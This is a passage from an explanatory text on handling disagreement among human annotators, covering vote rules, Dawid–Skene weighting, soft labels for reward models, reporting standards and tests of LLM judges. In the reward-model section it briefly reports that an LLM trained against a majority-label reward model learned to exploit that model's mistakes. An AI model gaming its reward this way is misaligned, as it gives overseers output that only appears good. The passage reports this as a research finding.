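Differences in personal strictness or taste also shrink, but the result still reflects the average taste of the available annotators. Suppose a third of the shop's customers dislike long replies but only a tenth of its annotators do. A panel of 300 from that pool will still report that about a tenth of people dislike them. The shop needs to recruit different annotators or give more weight to those who resemble the underrepresented customers.

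Extra labels also don't make up for missing information. When a customer with two open orders writes "cancel it", ten annotators can show how many people would guess the later order, but the order history might show which one the customer meant. Extra labels don't fix an outdated handbook or a vague question either.

Conflicts between standards are harder, because averaging appears to work. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an intraclass correlation of 0.09 means that an average score would need about 42 psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.8 (using the unrounded figure of 0.087). Three people are too few for a precise estimate, but a large enough panel would give a stable score. That score would lie between A's standard and C's, and the developer would still not know whether the chatbot has to tell users it is an AI.

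## Resolving and reporting disagreement

A and B gave different labels to 30 of the help desk's 100 replies. If the shop wants one label for each reply, it needs a rule for those 30. Depending on the rule, the share of replies labeled acceptable could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers in which people judged long texts written by language models. Only about 30% of the papers explained how they resolved disagreements. Of those, 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged the scores and 17% had the annotators reach a consensus.

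### Votes and averages

A majority vote needs K labels per item and no further work. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) notes that it assumes all annotators are equally reliable and make errors at random. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. Their majority is right 79% of the time, so using only the first annotator's labels would be more accurate.

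The majority can also change from one item to the next, as it might with late refund requests. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives an example from a hate-speech dataset in which two sentences contain the same phrase but get opposite labels because different people judged them.

With three or more categories, a vote can end in a tie. Projects may discard tied items or ask another annotator to label them. Discarding them makes the task look easier than it is, because tied items are usually hard. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five people labelled each conversation for types of mental manipulation, and the researchers kept every label that tied for first place.

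For scores on a scale, the usual choices are the mean and the median. Using the mean requires assuming that each step on the scale is the same size, and one extreme score can move the mean a long way. Scores of 4, 4 and 0 have a mean of 2.7 and a median of 4. Ignoring the 0, as the median does, is right if it was a slip, but it loses the one informed score if only the third annotator noticed that the reply wrongly gives customers 60 days to return a coat. The median is also less precise when there are no outliers. If errors follow a bell curve, the median of three scores has about 35% more error variance than the mean.

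The mean and median can also be a score that no annotator gave. Scores of 0, 0, 4 and 4 have a mean and median of 2, as do four scores of 2 from annotators who all found the reply mediocre.

### A third annotator or an expert

Asking for a third label only when two annotators differ saves money without changing the majority verdict, but the resulting labels are not equally reliable. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, the first two are both right on 49% of replies, both wrong on 9%, and split on 42%. The final label is right 84% of the time when the first two agree, but only 70% of the time when they split, because the third annotator then effectively decides alone.

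An expert can settle the split replies instead. The expert then makes 30 decisions rather than 100, and the method assumes that the expert is better than the annotators at the hard cases. Even an expert who is never wrong would raise overall accuracy only to 91%, because both annotators make the same mistake on 9% of replies and the expert never sees those. The shop can look for such mistakes by also sending the expert a random sample of the agreed replies.

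The expert also settles every contested case by a personal standard, which is a problem if the shop wants to know what customers think. The expert should decide before seeing A's and B's labels, or the decision may depend on which colleague the expert trusts more.

### Discussion until consensus

Resolving disagreement through discussion depends on annotators changing their minds for good reasons. When they do, discussion can correct a mistake that a majority vote would keep. For example, if only one annotator has read the new returns policy, they can show it to the others and overturn the majority.

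Resolving disagreements through discussion is expensive. If A and B spend five minutes on each of their 30 disputed replies, the shop pays for five hours of work. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, had at least two people answer 26 questions about each of 72 annotation projects, discuss their differences and pass any remaining ones to a third person. They estimated that the staff time, including the original labelling, cost about €6,300, or €88 per project.

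Discussion fails when people defer to whoever is most senior or sounds most confident. The consensus then reflects one person's judgment but looks more certain than a two-to-one vote. Annotators should therefore write down their labels and reasons before they meet, and the most junior should speak first. The shop should also record whose original label becomes the final one. If A's label is chosen in 27 of the 30 discussions, either A is usually right or B usually gives in. A third person who labels the same replies without hearing the arguments can help show which.

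*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) used a procedure that gives a lone dissenter some protection. The researchers calculated a majority vote, then each annotator reviewed it privately and flagged any label they disagreed with. The group discussed only the flagged items and those with no majority, and whoever had raised a flag gave their reasons first. Annotators could finish with "No consensus". They used a separate label, "Cannot say", when they agreed that nobody could tell whether the speech was toxic. The procedure doesn't show how often people gave in to the group during the meeting.

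A discussion is more useful if it also settles future cases. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), groups of two or three crowdworkers discussed items they had labelled differently, and nobody could leave until someone had proposed a guideline for later annotators. The researchers added five of these guidelines to the instructions for judging toxicity and six to those for judging word similarity.

### Weighting annotators by their accuracy

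The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, gives more weight to accurate annotators, and it estimates their accuracy from the labels alone. It works in a loop:

1. Guess the correct label for each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate how often each annotator is wrong.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to annotators who make fewer errors. Each item now has a probability, such as an 80% chance of being acceptable.
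4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using these probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

When two labels are equally likely beforehand, an annotator's weight is the natural logarithm of their odds of being right. An annotator who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1 and a weight of 0.41, and two of them have a combined weight of 0.81. If the accurate annotator accepts a reply and the other two reject it, the balance is 2.20 − 0.81 = 1.39 in favour of accepting, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the reply is acceptable. It would take six of the weaker annotators to outweigh the accurate one.

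The result changes if one label is much more common. Suppose 95% of replies are acceptable, and the accurate annotator rejects a reply that the other two accept. The chance that the reply is unacceptable is then only 17%.

The method can identify accurate annotators because they agree with others more often. The accurate annotator, D, agrees with each of the other two, E and F, on 58% of replies, but E and F agree with each other on only 52%. The table shows how the estimates change if the three have labelled many thousands of replies.

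| Stage | Estimated accuracy of D | Estimated accuracy of E and F | Chance that D is right when E and F both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the majority vote | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| One round later | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| Five rounds after the vote | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| When the numbers settle | 90% | 60% | 80% |

At first the method favors E and F, because the majority vote overstates their accuracy. With only 100 replies, each agreement rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so chance could hide the difference between 58% and 52%, and the method might never identify D as the best annotator.

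The full method estimates separate error rates for each label, which helps when annotators are strict or lenient. Suppose a strict annotator accepts 60% of good replies and 5% of bad ones. Their acceptance multiplies the odds that a reply is good by 12, while their rejection multiplies the odds that it is bad by only 2.4.

The value of the extra calculation depends on the data. In *To Aggregate or Not?*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues calculated that an iterative method of this kind often left fewer wrong labels than a majority vote, though it took much longer to run. But *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that such methods depend on an assumed model of how annotators err, and *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* calls majority voting a strong baseline.

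### When the method mistakes a view for an error

Methods like Dawid–Skene assume that each item has one true label and that disagreement obscures it. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) argue that systematic disagreement calls this assumption into question. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes the method as a way to explain away individual annotators' inconsistencies, which is useful for correcting mistakes but harmful when the inconsistencies are opinions.

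Suppose ten equally careful people label the shop's replies, and each matches the final label on 95% of ordinary replies. Two of them think blunt refusals are rude and reject them all, while the other eight don't mind them. If a fifth of the replies are blunt refusals, those two match the final label on only 76% of replies overall. A version of the method with one accuracy figure per person would then give each of them about 40% of the weight it gives each of the other eight, even on ordinary replies, which they judge just as well. A majority vote would also overrule them on blunt refusals, but it would count their other votes in full.

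The same thing can happen to a better-informed annotator. If one annotator has read the new returns policy and nine haven't, the method will rate the informed annotator as error-prone on returns.

The shop can check for this by reading the supposed errors. Careless errors should appear across all kinds of replies. If the errors cluster on one topic, or if two annotators keep making the same ones, the annotators may be using a different standard or know something the others don't.

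Munir and colleagues argue that projects which pursue high agreement scores have a reason to remove annotators or labels that disagree with the rest, and that majority votes tend to favour the dominant demographic group's view. They describe an alternative called jury learning, in which a developer chooses the make-up of a simulated jury and sees how it would judge an item. The shop could see how a jury with the same share of elderly customers as its customer base would vote. The developer still has to decide whose opinion counts, but choosing a jury makes that decision visible.

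### Training without a combined label

A project that trains a model can keep the disagreement. Suppose seven of ten annotators accept a reply. A soft label records this as 70% acceptable, and training penalises a model that predicts a probability *q* of acceptance by

−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*).

The penalty is smallest at *q* = 0.7. With a majority label, the penalty is −log *q*, which keeps falling until *q* reaches 1. Training on majority labels therefore pushes the model's predictions toward certainty, even for replies people disagree about.

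Training on the ten votes as separate examples gives the same average penalty as the soft label, although the individual training steps differ. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares soft labels with several ways of delivering votes one at a time, including one that shuffles an item's votes and uses the next vote on each pass through the data. *Dealing with Disagreements* uses one model to predict each annotator's labels separately, so the model can learn that a particular person always objects to a particular phrase.

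Uma and colleagues compared these kinds of training on six datasets, covering tasks such as identifying parts of speech and classifying photographs. When a large dataset had many labels per item from good annotators, models trained on soft labels were more accurate and matched the spread of opinion better than models trained on combined or gold labels. On the other datasets, training on gold and soft labels together generally gave the best accuracy.

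Soft labels need good annotators partly because much disagreement is ordinary error. In a dataset about what pronouns and similar expressions refer to, Uma and colleagues report disagreement on 64.3% of items but attribute only 12.6% of it to real ambiguity. Gold labels can be questionable too. One photograph in their collection has the gold label "street", although every annotator chose "inside city".

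Using mathematical bounds on a model's error, Wei and colleagues found that separate labels are preferable when annotators are few or often wrong. This seems to conflict with the results of Uma and colleagues, but disagreement means different things in the two studies. Wei and colleagues assume that every item has one correct label, so with many good annotators a majority vote removes nearly all the errors and leaves no useful disagreement to preserve. In the datasets where Uma and colleagues found soft labels best, some of the disagreement reflects the items themselves, and measuring it takes many good annotators.

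Separate labels can also help a model learn faster, provided the training method makes the right assumptions about how people label. Suppose 90% of careful annotators would accept a reply, but a fifth of all labels are random clicks. A model whose training doesn't correct for the random clicks will learn that 82% of people accept the reply. The majority vote will almost always be "accept" with or without them. Combined labels are therefore more robust when nobody knows where the errors come from and the team needs only a verdict, but a model can't learn from them how many people would disagree.

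### Reward models trained on split votes

The choice between soft and majority labels directly affects reward models. If three of four annotators prefer reply A to reply B, the soft label is 75%, and the Bradley–Terry formula fits it exactly when A's score is 1.10 higher than B's. With a majority label, the training loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical reward models on either soft labels or majority labels, then tested them on the RewardBench and PPE-P benchmarks. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

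| Training data | Benchmark | Accuracy, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Brier score, soft | Brier score, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Soft labels did better in three of the four comparisons, but majority labels were clearly better in the other. On PPE-P, both majority-label models gave worse probabilities than always answering 50%.

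The researchers then used the MultiPref reward models to train a small LLM. With the majority-label model, the LLM's results soon deteriorated because it learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Results held up better with the soft-label model, even though that model had scored lower on RewardBench. The reward models performed about equally well when they only had to pick the best of several finished replies. A larger reward model judged the results in both tests, so the study doesn't show what people would have thought of them.

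Soft labels don't distinguish indifference from strong disagreement. Two replies receive equal numbers whether every annotator was indifferent or half strongly preferred one reply and half the other. Fang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict both the average and the spread of each reply's quality. Preferences alone can't determine these values, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so the researchers added labels for whether each reply passed a low and a high bar of quality. With MultiPref data, one version reached 80.4% on RewardBench, but its 58.2% on PPE-P was slightly below the result for ordinary soft labels. The extra labels came from another AI model, so some of the RewardBench gain may come from that model's knowledge rather than from better treatment of disagreement.

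### What to report

Readers can't judge a combined label without knowing how the project made it. A report should give:

- the number of items (N), how the project chose them, and the number of annotators per item (K)
- who the annotators were, including any relevant expertise, language skills and training
- the full instructions
- raw agreement for each criterion, with a suitable coefficient and a confidence interval
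- agreement from before any discussion, since afterwards it will be close to 100%
- the rule for resolving disagreements, and how many items needed it
- the number of ties or disputes that remained, and what happened to them
- each annotator's individual labels, where privacy permits

For the help desk, most of this fits in a paragraph:

> Two support agents, each with over a year's experience, separately marked the same 100 randomly chosen replies as acceptable or unacceptable, using the attached instructions. They agreed on 70% (95% confidence interval 60% to 78%; Cohen's kappa 0.35, interval 0.15 to 0.54). They then discussed the other 30 and settled 26. The customer service director decided three, and we excluded the last because the customer's order history was missing.

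Mei and colleagues wrote a similar paragraph about their own study to show that good reporting can be brief. For yes-or-no questions, their paragraph gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54, while their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. This discrepancy shows why a report should say exactly which labels a figure describes.

### What papers leave out

Mei and colleagues checked each paper for 20 facts and found that more than half reported seven or fewer. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16, since not every fact applies to every study. Although they gave credit for any information, however thin, 23% of papers didn't give the number of annotators, about half didn't include the instructions, and only about half of those with more than one annotator reported agreement. None of the papers used a statistical power calculation to choose the sample size.

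Kunilovskaya and colleagues covered a longer period and reviewed 2,667 annotation projects from 1,603 language-technology papers. The table shows the share of projects for which they found no information.

| Missing information | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per item | 31% | 37% |
| Total number of annotators | 51% | 32% |
| Number of items | 12% | 15% |
| Accessible instructions | 80% | 60% |
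| Measure of agreement | 66% | 58% |
| Method of resolving disagreement | 77% | 76% |

Reporting has improved in several ways, but papers now omit K more often. The last two rows overstate the problem because they include projects with only one annotator, and the last row also counts projects that averaged the scores or kept every opinion. An LLM extracted the information and matched the researchers' agreed answers 80% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other.

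Projects that evaluated models reported consistently less than those that built datasets. Kunilovskaya and colleagues find this worrying because such evaluations often support a paper's main claims.

### Three reports from 2026

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested whether changing an LLM's internal activity would correct its false answers. Two annotators who didn't know which answers came from the altered model sorted them into five categories, such as "corrected", "partial" and "degraded". For the 25 answers that mattered most, the annotators agreed on 68% of the category labels (kappa 0.54) and on 84% when the only distinction was whether an answer was corrected (kappa 0.68). The researchers based their conclusions on this binary distinction and used the finer labels only as description. They also reported agreement from before the annotators resolved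 their disagreements, and released the original labels and the rules for resolving disagreements.

Falling back on two categories was reasonable because the study's main question was whether answers were corrected. But merging categories can never lower raw agreement, so the rise to 84% doesn't by itself show that the binary labels are good. With 25 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.68 runs from about 0.40 to 0.97, so the improvement over 0.54 could easily be chance. A project that merges categories should report agreement both before and after merging, as this study did, and should choose which categories to merge based on their meaning rather than the resulting kappa.

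When annotators tie, a report can give results both with and without the ties, as Thellmann and colleagues did in their study of Nordic and Baltic test questions. Their three annotators also chose between four kinds of knowledge a question might require, and all three chose differently on 23 of the 500 questions, 13 of which were Lithuanian. An LLM matched the majority label on 83.9% of the other 477 questions. Counting every tie as an error lowered the figure to 80.0%, so readers can see how much the ties could matter.

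*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had people rate how far passages written by LLMs leaned for or against a political position. The paper describes the raters' instructions and language skills, states that they were unpaid, and reports how many passages they couldn't judge. Two raters of English passages gave the same score 62.1% of the time and came within one point of each other 89.5% of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.60, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.74. Spanish, Greek and Russian had only one rater each, so agreement in those languages is unknown.

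### Releasing individual labels

Other researchers can use the individual labels to try a different voting rule, look for unusually strict annotators or train on the full spread of opinion. Each annotator needs a code that stays the same across items, because vote totals alone don't show whether the same person dissented every time.

A code doesn't always protect an annotator's identity. If the shop employs one Danish speaker and publishes the annotators' languages, colleagues will know who rejected the reply the manager liked best. The shop could leave out the language, or publish only the number of votes for each label. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn that researchers shouldn't respond to calls for better reporting by collecting sensitive personal details they don't need. The project should tell annotators before they start what it will publish about them, since people who expect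 their employer to read their labels may be less willing to disagree.

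## Testing an automated judge against human labels that disagree

Many teams now pay people to label only a few hundred outputs. They use those labels to check an automated judge, which then labels everything else. The help desk could have people label 200 replies and then run the judge on the 10,000 replies its LLM writes each week. Mistakes in the 200 labels distort the shop's estimate of how good the judge is, and the shop relies on that estimate to decide whether to trust thousands of labels that nobody will check.

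The shop needs to check its judge against human labels because LLM judges do well on some tasks and badly on others. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025) tested 11 LLMs on 20 datasets with human labels. The models' reliability depended on which quality they judged, how expert the human annotators were, and whether a person or a model had written the text.

### What a perfect judge would score

A and B agree on 70% of the help-desk replies. Suppose every reply has a right answer, each annotator finds it 82% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. They are then both right on 67% of replies and both wrong on 3%, which adds up to the 70%. A judge that is always right would match A on 82% of replies, because A is wrong on the other 18%.

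A judge can agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other, so human agreement is not a ceiling on the judge's score. The score depends on how many people's labels are combined into the gold label, since a majority vote is right more often than one person.

| Judge's true accuracy | Match with one annotator | Match with a majority of three | Match with a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
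| 70% | 63% | 67% | 68% |
| 82% | 70% | 77% | 79% |
| 90% | 76% | 83% | 87% |
| 100% | 82% | 91% | 96% |

A judge exactly as accurate as A and B matches a majority of three 77% of the time. A team that compares this with the 70% agreement between two people will wrongly conclude that the judge is better than a person. But if A is one of the three voters, the judge will look worse than A, who will match the majority 85% of the time because A's own vote helps decide it. To compare them fairly, the team has to score the judge and A against the same labels, excluding A's own.

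Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that even a person wouldn't score 100% against a majority label. The highest possible score depends on the task, and without knowing it, nobody can tell whether a judge's score of 75% is good.

Improving a judge's accuracy from 82% to 90% raises its agreement with one annotator by only 5 percentage points, because label errors shrink the measured gap between judges. With 200 labelled replies, each agreement score has a margin of error of about 6 points.

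A judge scores higher when it makes the same mistakes as the annotators. If 10 of the 100 replies depend on the new returns policy and every annotator applies the old one, a judge whose prompt contains the old policy will score 10 points higher than an otherwise identical judge whose prompt contains the new one.

### When there is no right answer

An agreement rate of 70% could also mean that customers are unanimous about 40 of the 100 replies and evenly divided over the other 60. Two people would then agree on all of the 40 and, on average, half of the 60. On a divided reply, one more person's label is equally likely to go either way, and so is the majority label of any odd-sized panel. The best possible judge would therefore match the human label 70% of the time, whether that label came from one person, a majority of three or a majority of eleven. In this case, the human agreement rate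 is the highest score a judge can expect, and adding annotators won't raise it.

As with HealthBench's pairs of physicians, two labels per reply can't show which case applies.

Or perhaps 82% of customers would accept any given reply and 18% would reject it. The bottom row of the table then applies to a judge that accepts every reply. Its score rises from 82% to 96% as the panel grows from one person to five, although it never reflects the view of the 18%. If the shop cares about those customers, it should compare the judge with the distribution of labels instead of a combined label.

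### GDPval's automated grader

For *GDPval*, OpenAI trained an automated GPT-5-based grader to choose between a professional's document and an LLM's the way an expert would. The grader agreed with individual experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8%. Both figures give half credit when only one of the two graders calls a tie.

This is a fair comparison, because both figures use one expert's judgement as the standard. It suggests that the grader is a worse substitute for an expert than a second expert would be. If every comparison had a right answer, there were no ties, and errors were independent, these rates would mean that the experts are right about 82% of the time and the grader about 74%, so the 5-point gap in agreement would correspond to a gap of about 8 points in accuracy.

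The half credit makes the grader's 65.7% less impressive than it looks, since calling every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Experts rarely preferred GPT-4o's documents, so if ties are ignored, a grader that always chose the professional's document would agree with them on about 87% of those comparisons.

OpenAI left 12 of the 220 public tasks out of the grader's score because the grader couldn't assess them reliably. The grader has no internet access, runs only Python code, displays some fonts incorrectly and is poor at processing sounds other than speech.

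GDPval's automated grader agreed less with experts when it judged documents from OpenAI's more capable models. For other companies' models, its agreement with experts came closer to the agreement between experts. GDPval links this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. Low agreement alone doesn't show whether the grader rates a model too high or too low, but comparing each model's win rates under the grader and the experts would. If the grader does favour related models, it could rank them too high even if its average agreement with experts is good. OpenAI still recommends expert graders and doesn't consider the automated one a full substitute.

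### The alternative annotator test

A team that wants to stop hiring annotators needs to know whether the judge is at least as good as the next person it would hire. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a way to find out. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator, say A.
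2. For each item, measure how well the judge matches the remaining annotators, and how well A matches them. With categories, this is the share of them who gave the same label.
3. Count the items on which the judge does at least as well as A, and those on which A does at least as well as the judge. An item on which they do equally well counts for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share of items is significantly higher than A's share minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
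5. Repeat this for every other annotator, and correct for the number of tests, since each extra test is another chance for the judge to win by luck.
6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose annotators A, B and C label 100 replies, and the judge gives the same label as A on 75 of them. On the other 25, B and C both agree with A 12 times, both agree with the judge 8 times, and split 5 times. The judge matches B and C at least as well as A does on 88 replies (75 + 8 + 5), and A matches them at least as well as the judge does on 92 (75 + 12 + 5).

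Whether the judge beats A now depends on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge beats A (*p* < 0.001), even though it matched B and C slightly less well than A did. With an allowance of 0.1, it doesn't (*p* = 0.09).

The allowance is larger for experts because their labels cost more, which makes experts easier for a judge to beat. In an early version of the study, nearly every judge passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that a researcher can justify, and the harm a wrong label could do can be part of the justification. An allowance of 0.2 is probably too generous for a judge that screens medical advice, even if doctors' labels are expensive.

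The researchers tested six LLMs, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one LLM passed with some form of prompting. Without examples in the prompt, no LLM passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. Two passed on SummEval after they added four examples.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time, while two people agreed 66% of the time. Despite its slightly higher rate, GPT-4o failed to beat any of the three annotators in the test. This doesn't prove that it was worse than they were, because the test is hard to pass when there are few items or the annotators are inconsistent, and the dataset had only 120 comparisons with about two labels each.

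Results also varied between criteria within a dataset. All the LLMs tested on photographs of skin lesions passed for questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape. A team whose judge applies several criteria should therefore test it on each one separately.

The test has the same weakness as raw agreement when one label is very common. In the shop's second batch, each annotator accepted 95 of 100 replies. A judge that accepted everything would differ from A on only five replies, so it could fall at most 5 points behind and would pass. Something similar happened on SummEval, where people gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency. The small model Mistral-v3 also gave mostly top scores, and it ranked above the other LLMs although its scores correlated with people's at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

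They also proved that a judge does best on the test by reproducing the annotators' majority vote, or their average if the labels are scores, so a judge that correctly applied the new returns policy would lose to annotators who didn't know about it.

A company that relies on one domain expert can use a variant that treats the expert's labels as the gold labels. The judge has to match the expert better than other people do. For example, the shop could check whether the judge matches the customer service director more often than A and B do.

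### Replacing one member of a group

He, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could join a group of annotators without changing how much the group agrees (*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*). They calculated Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people, replaced one person's labels with the model's, and calculated it again. They repeated this for each person and tested whether the average alpha stayed within a small margin of the original. They based the margin on how much alpha differs between two separate groups of people. The method needs at least four annotators and 80 items.

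In the first experiment, GPT-4o mini rated films from 1 to 5 as "an average movie watcher", and in the second, it judged whether politicians' statements were true.

| Dataset | Alpha, people only | Alpha with the model | Alpha with random labels | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | Passed (*p* = 0.004) |
| PolitiFact (statements) | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | Failed (*p* = 0.155) |

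The model hardly changed alpha on PolitiFact, but it failed the test there because alpha varied too much to rule out a larger difference. The table is weak evidence about the model because people barely agreed with each other, and because the groups had 19 members for the films and 43 for the statements, so replacing one person could not change alpha much. Even random labels lowered alpha on PolitiFact by only 0.008.

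The *p*-values are also hard to interpret, because the method resamples the data many times and counts each resample as a new observation. On MovieLens, *p* tended to fall as He and colleagues took more resamples, even though they had collected no new labels.

The alternative annotator test favours a judge that predicts the majority, while the group-replacement test favours one that disagrees with people about as much as they disagree with each other. Matching human disagreement makes more sense for film ratings, where researchers want a typical viewer's opinion, than for political statements, which are true or false. A model that labelled these statements correctly might fail the group-replacement test because it made the group more consistent.

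Omar and colleagues, who include all three designers of the alternative annotator test, also raise this objection. Their own test, published in November 2026, accepts a judge that raises agreement. It draws three human labels for each item and replaces one with the judge's label. It then compares alpha before and after the replacement, over hundreds of random resamples of the items. The judge passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) grows by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed set needs an alpha above 0.56. Every item needs at least three human labels, but different people can label different items, which the other two tests don't allow.

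Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs as judges on 20 datasets. With their standard prompt, which asked the model to reason step by step, the judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%). The next table shows how alpha changed on five datasets when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one person in three.

| Dataset | Three people | Two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CEBaB: opinions in restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.79 |
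| SummEval: quality of summaries | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| MultiPref: preferences between replies | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| DICES: safety of chatbot conversations | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Persuasion: persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Every judge passed on CEBaB and none passed on Persuasion, so success on one task doesn't reliably predict success on another. The pass rate rose to 47% when the researchers counted each judge's best result from up to five ways of prompting it. Some of that increase may be due to chance, since repeated attempts on the same items give a judge more opportunities to pass.

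One dataset, of photographs, had known correct labels, so the test could be checked directly. People labelled 94% of the photographs correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

About 100 items were often enough for a good judge to pass the test. But Omar and colleagues advise against using it when human alpha is below 0.2, because in simulations a judge that labelled at random began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1. By that standard, people agreed too little in both of He and colleagues' datasets for a replacement test to be very informative.

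### Keeping only the items people agree on

Some projects remove disputed items before testing a judge, which usually makes the judge look better. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* measured the size of this effect for two automated judges, one that answered yes or no and one that gave a score from 1 to 5. It tested how well each judge matched the most common of the five human labels on each reply.

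| Agreement among the five people | Yes/no judge | 1-to-5 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only two gave the most common label | 0.755 | 0.34 |
| Three or four agreed | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| All five agreed | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Since only about a quarter of the replies had unanimous labels, the yes/no judge's result over all replies must be between about 0.80 and 0.83. A project that kept only the unanimous replies would report 0.93 for this judge, and 0.63 instead of about 0.41 to 0.44 for the 1-to-5 judge.

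The researchers take disagreement as a sign that a reply is hard to judge, but the gold labels are also less accurate on disputed replies, which alone could lower the judge's scores. If five annotators are each right 82% of the time, with independent errors, a unanimous label is right more than 99.9% of the time and a three-to-two majority only 82% of the time. Even a perfect judge would therefore score much lower on the disputed replies. An expert could relabel a sample of them to show how much of the drop comes from the judge's errors.

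A team can reasonably leave out items that are unreadable or lack essential information, if it reports how many. But the shop can't leave out disputed replies once the judge is in use, because nobody will have labelled them beforehand. It should report the judge's score at each level of agreement, as this study did, and for all replies together.

### When several labels are defensible

An annotator may think a blunt but correct refusal could reasonably be labeled either acceptable or unacceptable. If the form allows only one label, people and automated judges may choose differently even when they interpret the reply the same way. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose letting annotators give a "response set" of every label they consider reasonable.

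Suppose 60 of 100 replies are clearly acceptable, and people consider either label reasonable for the other 40. When forced to choose, they reject 32 of the 40. Judge X also marks those 40 replies as open to either label, but accepts all 40 when forced to choose. Judge Y rejects all 40 as clearly unacceptable.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Matches people's forced choices | 68 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
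| Matches the labels people consider reasonable | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The usual test would select Y. If the shop then used Y to block unacceptable replies, it would block 40 that people consider defensible.

The later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers nine commercial LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, judges selected by forced-choice labels performed 31% worse than judges selected by response sets.

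For a pass/fail question, the shop could get the same information by adding a third option, "either is reasonable", and telling annotators to use it whenever they think both labels fit. Even with response sets, annotators may make careless mistakes or disagree, for example when one considers only "acceptable" reasonable and another only "unacceptable". Guerdan and colleagues therefore treat carelessness, different readings of the task and the effect of forced choices as separate sources of variation.

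They also recommend testing a judge on the decision it will be used for. If the shop wants to block bad replies, it should measure how often the judge and people would block the same ones. If it wants to know what share of replies is bad, a judge that makes many mistakes may still give a good estimate, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out.

### Panels of models

Some teams use several models as judges and take a majority vote, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine LLMs from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main experiment, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli used their majority vote as the gold label.

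The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

Kohli converted the overlap into a number of effective votes, using the same correction as for criteria that come from one report. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Adding more similar models could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The corresponding figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8 across three datasets, so people's mistakes overlapped too, but far less.

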